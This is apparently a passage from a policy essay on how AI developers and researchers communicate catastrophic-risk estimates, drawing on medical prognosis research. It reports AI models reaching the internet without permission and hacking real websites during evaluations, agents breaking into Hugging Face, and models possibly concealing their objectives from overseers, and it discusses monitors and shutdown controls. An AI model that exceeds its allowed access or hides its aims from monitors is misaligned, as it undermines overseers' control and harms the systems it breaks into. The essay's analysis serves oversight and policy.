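Anthropic also presented the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. That claim depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the race, which its critics dispute. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking appeared the day before the shares went on sale. The statement, led by the Center for AI Safety, soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

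### "Low" risk from the models of July 2026

Anthropic has published assessments of its own models since 2025. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It assesses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, describes the report's reasoning in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

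For misalignment, Anthropic asks how much catastrophic harm its current models might cause by deliberately working against people. A model could sabotage safety research, for example, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic divides the expected harm into parts, according to whether it knows about the misalignment and whether the misalignment appears in many situations or only in particular ones. The harm from each part is the product of three terms:

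expected harm = chance of the misalignment × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of hidden misalignment that would cause 10,000 units of harm without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent three-quarters of that harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.25, or 25 units.

Anthropic states its conclusions about these terms in words. It considers severe hidden misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. If "very unlikely" means 10% instead of 1%, the answer in the example rises from 25 units to 250. On the US intelligence agencies' scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, which would be an alarming chance that a company's best model is secretly working against it. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition, but doesn't know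 how anyone could measure the terms.

The argument depends most on the claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against their overseers without being caught. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they did. Anthropic therefore treats the absence of serious plots in its records as evidence that there were none. It acknowledges that the models may be better at hiding, and may recognise tests more often, than it thinks.

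Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found this out only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. It had missed the problem because it hadn't looked, not because a model had deceived it, but this still weakens an argument that depends on the company having looked.

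Anthropic's final rating also combines how likely harm is with how confident the company is in its evidence, which climate scientists try to keep separate. Anthropic says its arguments supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. If the rating is meant to express a probability, raising it was right, because a forecaster who sees more ways to be wrong should often raise a very small estimate. But officials can't tell how much of the increase came from more dangerous models and how much from doubts about the evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, which could have affected both.

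More simply, the total risk could not have been rated "very low" because Anthropic rated one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

### Four verdicts in ten months

The August rating was the first above the lowest category. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic then assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a stronger model in April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

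| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | All models held on 15 July | "Low" |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still labelled it "very low". It deserves credit for adding that the risk was higher, since readers would have missed the change from the label alone. But they still couldn't tell whether the risk had risen from 0.01% to, say, 0.02% or 1%.

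Outsiders have reviewed some of these verdicts. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. For the August edition, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

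Reviewers had different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto matters even when unused, because readers can't see the reviews that a company has blocked.

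An earlier verdict also turned out to rest on a false assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. When Anthropic disclosed this in August, it also revised its February safety verdict for the worse. If the company didn't know about the gap in February, the original verdict was an honest error rather than softening, but readers couldn't have told the difference from the wording.

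### OpenAI's safeguards and capability levels

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised around what the company does to contain a model during research, use inside the company and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research, it also has a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

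Such details are easier to check than a rating of "very low", because an inspector could give the order and time the response. But an official can't learn from them how much risk remains. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York council that OpenAI took days to find out what its agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face.

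OpenAI's main scale measures what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a "Critical" model, it must also do this during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first "Critical" model, Astra. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

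A "Critical" model can be less likely to cause a disaster than a "High" one if its safeguards work better. Suppose that, without safeguards, the "Critical" model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the "High" model has a 2% chance. If safeguards remove 99% of the first risk and half of the second, the remaining risks are 0.1% and 1%. The company must decide how much remaining risk is small enough, and the public can't tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimized" what it decided.

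OpenAI would like to use a more demanding method called a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be difficult. A week later, OpenAI's witness Morgan Dwyer told the New York council that nobody should train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can control it. Dwyer may have meant a less formal kind of case, but if not, OpenAI was recommending a standard that it had just said it was still working towards.

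### How "very low" and "over 10%" can both be sincere

Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the October 2025 pilot, which rated the risk from Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Eleven months later, he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He could have agreed with the pilot's rating and held this view at the same time.

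The pilot assessed the models one company had in use, while Hubinger's estimate covered every model any company might build in ten years. A risk that is small for each model can become large over a decade, as the table shows for three invented cases.

| Models built over ten years | Risk from the first model | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20, all equally risky | 0.5% | About 10% |
| 100, all equally risky | 0.1% | About 10% |
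| 10, each twice as risky as the last | 0.01% | About 10% |

(The total is the chance of at least one catastrophe, if each model's risk is independent of the others.)

The third case is probably closest to what worried researchers expect. The first seven models would each have a risk below 1%, so a company could truthfully publish seven reassuring reports in a row. The tenth model would have a risk of about 5%, roughly half of the total. Smoking is similar in that a single cigarette almost never kills anyone, but smoking eventually kills about half of people who never quit.

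The main evidence for the low ratings is also a reason for concern about later models. Anthropic thinks its current models are safe largely because they are too weak to deceive their overseers. That gives little reassurance about the much more capable models that AI companies are trying to build, and Anthropic told investors that its models are already getting better at concealing their objectives.

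The two estimates also concern different harms. The pilot's covered actions that might contribute to a later catastrophe, while Hubinger's was about everyone dying. The pilot's category is broader and should, all else equal, have the higher probability, which makes the contrast between the estimates larger.

Someone who sees only the "10%" headline might mistakenly think that a chatbot on sale today has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and try to ban it. If they see only "very low", they might vote against any limit on future models because they think AI development as a whole is safe. A legislator deciding whether to let a company sell one model needs an estimate of the risk from that model, while one deciding whether to slow the whole industry needs an estimate of the risk from AI development overall.

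Both estimates can be wrong even if they are consistent with each other. To check whether a company's views are consistent, an official could ask how it expects its rating to change over the next three models, and which rating would make it stop. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to forecast the risk from future models, though he accepts that 186 pages is already a lot.

Both companies discuss the longer path in their policy documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends industry-wide measures to keep catastrophic risks low. OpenAI has called for international agreement on when development "should slow or stop", and cites its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution". People use extreme caution with risks of both 1% and 20%, so a legislator can't infer the missing probability from that phrase.

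### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The law doesn't prescribe a scale for describing risk, so a developer can comply by calling a risk "very low", as long as that isn't false or misleading.

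The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They may give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely", or as numerical ranges. The full report on each model goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

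A company may also define catastrophe in more than one way. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California and EU rules, and notes in it that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same threshold as California's law. An official comparing the two frameworks should therefore check the definitions before comparing the risks.

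Neither set of rules requires a company to estimate the chance that AI development as a whole ends in catastrophe. The EU code comes closest, because it asks developers to set risk tiers and forecast when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office would learn from such a forecast how long a "low" rating is likely to last.

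## What carries over from medicine to AI, with a model statement

Legislators who want to know the chance that AI development as a whole ends in catastrophe will have to ask individuals, as patients ask their doctors. Medical research can help them with some steps between forecast and decision more than with others.

| Step | Medicine | AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster believes | Hospice doctors expected 75 days, and patients lived 26 | Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction | Badly |
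| What the forecaster says | Doctors would have been frank with 37% of patients | A few insiders say that leaders sound calmer in public | Plausibly, but nobody has measured it |
| What the listener understands | Relatives took a 5% chance of survival to mean 15% | Journalists altered Evan Hubinger's forecast within days | Well |
| What the listener does | Patients who expected to live longer wanted more treatment | No one has compared officials' estimates with their votes | Unknown |

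Most of the error in the Chicago study came from the doctors' own beliefs, which were too hopeful. This doesn't show that AI researchers are too hopeful as well, since doctors tended to be too pessimistic about patients with years to live. The methods are more useful than the results because they work whichever way the errors go. Researchers can ask AI forecasters what they believe and, separately, what they would say, and can ask officials what they heard.

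### Forecasts that nobody can score

Christakis (1999) suggested in *Prognostication and Bioethics* that doctors track the accuracy of their prognoses, as they already do for diagnoses, and thought this might make them more accurate and more confident. Hospice doctors can do this because they usually learn within weeks whether a forecast was right, but people who forecast human extinction cannot.

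The nearest substitute is to score the same people on their forecasts of smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by then. Other forecasts can be checked sooner, such as the experts' expectation that Americans would report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid.

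Someone whose estimates on such questions are far too high year after year probably exaggerates AI's harms in general. But a good record of forecasting cybercrime is little evidence that someone can forecast extinction. Patients can reasonably trust a doctor with a good record even if she doesn't explain her forecast. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no such record, so she should explain more of her reasoning.

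### Who creates the danger and who profits

Christakis argued that doctors have a moral duty to make prognoses, because they have knowledge and power that patients lack. He thought the burden should fall on whoever is better able to bear it because of their training, authority and "lack of vulnerability". AI companies have the training and authority, and they see their models before anyone else does. But their staff are as vulnerable as everyone else. Unlike a cancer specialist, an AI researcher who forecasts extinction is forecasting her own death and her children's. In that respect she resembles the relatives of intensive care patients, whose estimates were less reliable than the doctors'.

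The person warning about a danger from AI may also be helping to cause it. A better medical comparison for an AI company is a surgeon describing the risks of an operation, because the surgeon would create those risks and often earns money by operating. Informed consent addresses this conflict by requiring the surgeon to explain the risks beforehand and letting the patient refuse. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill cannot refuse, and they own no shares in the companies.

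A financial interest gives listeners a reason to check a private estimate, though it doesn't always make the estimate too low. Surgeons, for example, tend to overestimate the risk of death soon after surgery. In a footnote, Christakis warned that a doctor could manipulate a prognosis for "self-serving ends", and he advised doctors to watch themselves for this. Policing itself is too much to ask of a company with billions of dollars at stake. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) concluded that, without independent oversight, AI companies could not resist the profit motive to cut corners on safety.

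Feeling responsible may also affect what people are willing to say. Christakis expected doctors to be more comfortable warning a patient with a gene for lung cancer than warning a smoker, even if both had the same risk, because a gene seems fixed, so the doctor feels less responsible. If AI developers are similar, they will find it easier to say that superintelligence is coming no matter who builds it than to say that their own next model could contribute to a disaster.

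### Deciding for millions

A patient who accepts a 10% risk of dying in surgery also gets the benefit if it goes well, but an official who accepts a 10% risk from AI accepts it for everyone. The official's position is more like that of relatives deciding for an unconscious patient, who are supposed to choose what the patient would have wanted. However, the relatives have only one person to consider, while the official has millions who want different things.

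Many of those people would like AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The people who bear the risk can therefore want something different from the people who decide about it, which is a smaller problem when a patient decides for herself. The polls don't show that the public thinks extinction is likely, since someone could want a slowdown because of jobs or electricity bills.

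An official therefore has to judge both how large the risk is and how large a risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) combined these questions in a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. An expert on AI can help with the first question but has no special authority on the second.

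Scale also changes which risks count as small. Many patients would accept a 0.1% risk of death for a useful operation. A 0.1% risk of human extinction amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, although either everyone would die or nobody would. A patient may decline to hear her prognosis, but an official who declines to hear the odds also decides for people who might have wanted him to know them.

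### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

Another reason doctors keep quiet is that they fear a grim forecast will come true because they made it. Christakis studied this belief at length in *Death Foretold*, his book on prognosis. By one measure, 73% of doctors believed that a favourable prediction can help cause a good outcome, and 61% that an unfavourable one can help cause a bad outcome.

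Doctors described three ways this could happen. The patient might hear the forecast and become depressed or stop taking the medicine. The doctor might neglect a patient she expects to die. Some doctors also felt that a forecast could act directly, in an almost magical way, even if the patient never heard it. Christakis thought these beliefs encourage a "ritualization of optimism", in which doctors make their forecasts more hopeful because they think hope helps patients heal.

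A prognosis can cause deaths by changing what doctors do. Wilkinson (2009), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care*, examines cases in which doctors withhold life-sustaining treatment because they expect the patient to die. Suppose doctors expect 100 patients to die and stop treating all of them, although 20 would have lived with full treatment. All 100 die, the forecasts look perfect, and the next doctor concludes that such patients never survive. So even in medicine, whether patients die is not always a fair test of a forecast. Wilkinson notes that we could also think of such forecasts as "self-reinforcing", since the patients usually had some chance of dying anyway.

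Forecasts about rivals in AI could be self-fulfilling in the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Jacob Coxon describes similar thinking at Anthropic, where he says people "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Suppose America and China would each pause if they thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so, but each puts the chance at 20%. Neither pauses, and both conclude that they were right about the other. As with Wilkinson's patients, the result can't show whether the forecast was true all along, because China might have refused to pause whatever America did.

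Even the almost magical version may have a counterpart in AI. Developers train AI models on huge amounts of human writing, including many predictions that AI will turn against people, and some researchers worry that models could learn to behave as those predictions describe. If they are right, developers could filter the training data, which would be a better remedy than keeping the forecast from legislators.

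### Warnings that look false because people heeded them

A doctor who tells a smoker that she will probably die of lung disease hopes to be wrong. If the smoker quits and lives to 90, the warning may have saved her, but it will look like a bad forecast. Warnings about the "millennium bug", a fault that many people expected to disable computers on 1 January 2000, had the same problem. Programmers spent years fixing the fault, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was serious.

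The same could happen to a warning about AI. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller AI disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. They thought a catastrophe less likely partly because they expected people to take warnings seriously.

A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against a 10% forecast, even if everyone had ignored the forecast. Suppose a legislator thinks the real ten-year risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, she should still give the 10% figure a 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47%, chance of having been right. If governments acted on the warning, and their action would have cut a 10% risk to 2%, that chance rises to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.999), or 49.5%. The public would probably judge the forecaster much more harshly. Forecasters can protect themselves a little by saying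 in advance what their forecasts assume governments will do.

Hoping to be proved wrong also tempts forecasters to exaggerate. Campaigners may overstate the danger because they think fear leads to laws, much as doctors may give overly hopeful forecasts because they think hope helps patients recover. But an official who hears that extinction is nearly certain may give up, like the doctor who neglects a dying patient.

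In *The Bad News First*, Christakis (2007) answered doctors' fears by arguing that a realistic forecast need not make anyone pessimistic and should turn attention to the quality of the life that remains. That argument is less useful for AI, because the main reason to tell a legislator about the risk is that she might reduce it. That possibility also makes the case for telling her stronger than the case for telling a patient whom no treatment can save.

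### Finding a disinterested second opinion

After the Chicago study, Christakis and Lamont proposed that doctors get second opinions from colleagues with no personal stake in the patient. Independent assessors such as METR can do something similar for AI, but they need access from the company whose models they examine, whereas a patient can go to any doctor who will see her. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release. A law could remove this discretion by naming the assessors and guaranteeing them access.

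Independent assessors may still share the companies' assumptions, especially if they come from the same small community of safety researchers. People from other professions may see the same events differently. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, as saying that the summer's break-ins by AI models had "generally been security incidents". He thought better security might be a more attainable place to start than alignment, though he would not predict the future. His employer sells security services, so he isn't entirely disinterested either. Officials who can't find a disinterested assessor can still consult people with different interests.

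Larger surveys dilute the influence of any one community, but the results still depend on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The answers gave a very different picture from the public debate about extinction. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry most about something more likely, such as misinformation, so the survey can't replace asking researchers how likely they think extinction is.

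Anonymous surveys of AI companies' staff would address a different problem, the fear of speaking openly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running one with Coventry University for employees of six leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI asks them what concerns they know of, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. To exclude impostors, the survey includes small questions only real employees should be able to answer. Nervous employees may notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

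The topics AIWI lists do not include the probability of a catastrophe. AIWI could add the two questions that Lamont and Christakis asked doctors, about what they believed and what they would say. According to The Information, AI companies have lobbied against laws that protect whistleblowers by arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. But a staff member's estimate of the risk of extinction does not reveal a trade secret. Anonymity would not remove every bias, since employees would still own shares and worried people might be more likely to reply.

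Christakis excused individual doctors who avoid prognosis, but not the profession, because research on prognosis cannot harm a patient. Similarly, an AI engineer may have good reasons not to discuss extinction with a journalist, but the industry has no comparable reason to avoid finding out what its staff believe about the risk.

### A model statement

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company believes, as Hubinger does, that the chance of extinction from AI within a decade is "over 10%", and a legislator asks her how large the risk is. She might give the answer below, in which numbers marked with a dagger (†) are illustrative but the survey results are real.

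> If AI companies keep racing and governments pass no new binding rules, I think there is about a 15%† chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036. This is my own view, not my company's, and I own shares in the company. My estimate combines a 50%† chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people by then with a 30%† chance that it would then kill everyone. The evidence is thin, and another year of research could easily move my estimate to anywhere from 5%† to 35%†. I'm worried because nobody has a reliable way to make such an AI do what we want, and because AI models have already broken into real companies' computers during tests. But I think the risk from today's models is low, some security experts see the break-ins as ordinary security failures, and killing everyone would be very hard even for a capable AI. Most forecasters give lower figures than mine. Even assuming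 AI advances rapidly, the typical expert in a survey this year put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%. In 2022, the typical forecaster with an excellent record on short-term questions put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. My estimate would fall to 5%† if America and China both limited how fast AI can take over AI research and inspectors could check, but only to 14%† if my company alone stopped. It would also fall to 5%† if outsiders secretly trained harmful goals into advanced models and our tests caught every one, and it would rise to 30%† if we found that a model had been deceiving us for months.

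This takes about two minutes to say. She gives a best guess as well as a minimum. She also gives the two parts of her estimate, so a legislator who disagrees with one can replace it. If he thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone builds such an AI by 2036, he can multiply that by her 30% and get 6%.

Her range differs from the best and worst cases that cancer doctors give. Doctors can say how long the luckiest tenth of similar patients live, but she has no similar worlds to count. Her 5% to 35% describes how far her own opinion might move, so the legislator can also see from it that research could be worth paying for. Andrew Lohn would say that her estimate mostly reflects ignorance.

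The disagreement with other experts is larger than it sounds, because their 5% covers a less severe disaster and a longer period. In the survey, the median expert gave 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, so a straight line between those estimates would give about 2% by September 2036. The experts also assumed very powerful AI, and her figure on a similar assumption is 30%. If AI progress is slow, their estimates fall to 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050.

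The international limit she mentions goes further than the July letter from AI companies' staff. According to Fortune (2026), the staff wanted an international effort to develop the means to slow down, while her 5% assumes that governments would use those means. When she has finished, she can ask the legislator how he would describe the risk to a colleague, and correct him if he says that she thinks everyone will probably die.

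### The same statement, softened and inflated

The same researcher could soften her forecast like this:

> Some people have warned that very advanced AI could pose serious risks if developers lack appropriate safeguards. Experts disagree, and nobody can predict the future. The risk from today's models is low, and my company is working hard to keep it that way.

Or she could inflate it:

> The people building AI know that it will probably kill us all by 2030. Their models have already escaped and attacked companies, and no serious expert thinks we are safe. Only a permanent ban can save us.

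| Part of the forecast | Model statement | Softened version | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills everyone | Blurred to "serious risks" | Unchanged |
| Period | By September 2036 | Left out | Shortened to 2030 |
| Probability | About 15%† | Reduced to "could" | Raised to "probably", or over 50% |
| Conditions | Companies race, no new binding rules | Replaced by a lack of "appropriate safeguards" | Left out |
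| Range | 5% to 35%† | Replaced by "nobody can predict the future" | Replaced by "know" |
| Whose view | Her own, and she owns shares | "Some people", and no mention of her shares | Everyone who builds AI |
| Evidence | For and against | Only the reassuring part | Only the alarming part |
| Disagreement | Most forecasters give lower figures, with two examples | Mentioned without its direction or size | Denied |
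| What would lower the risk | An international limit with inspections | Her company's own efforts | Only a permanent ban |
| What would change her mind | Two possible discoveries | Left out | Left out |

The inflated version is easier to detect than the softened one, because anyone can find a serious expert who disagrees with it. Every sentence of the softened version could be true, so a listener could detect the softening only by knowing what she really believes or by asking her for a number and a date.

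The two versions would also lead to different mistakes. A legislator who hears the softened version has no reason to act before the company reports a problem. If he hears the inflated version, he may reject an inspection system that would take five years to set up, because he thinks everyone will be dead by then.

Journalists did both things to Hubinger's post within two days, probably without meaning to. Maxwell's article quoted the post in full, but its opening paragraph changed "over 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards". On the website Auton AI News, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and moved the date forward by six years, although the article's text reported the forecast correctly. A speaker can't prevent such changes but can make them less likely. The model statement puts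 the event, date, probability and main conditions in its first sentence, so anyone who quotes only that sentence will pass on most of the forecast.
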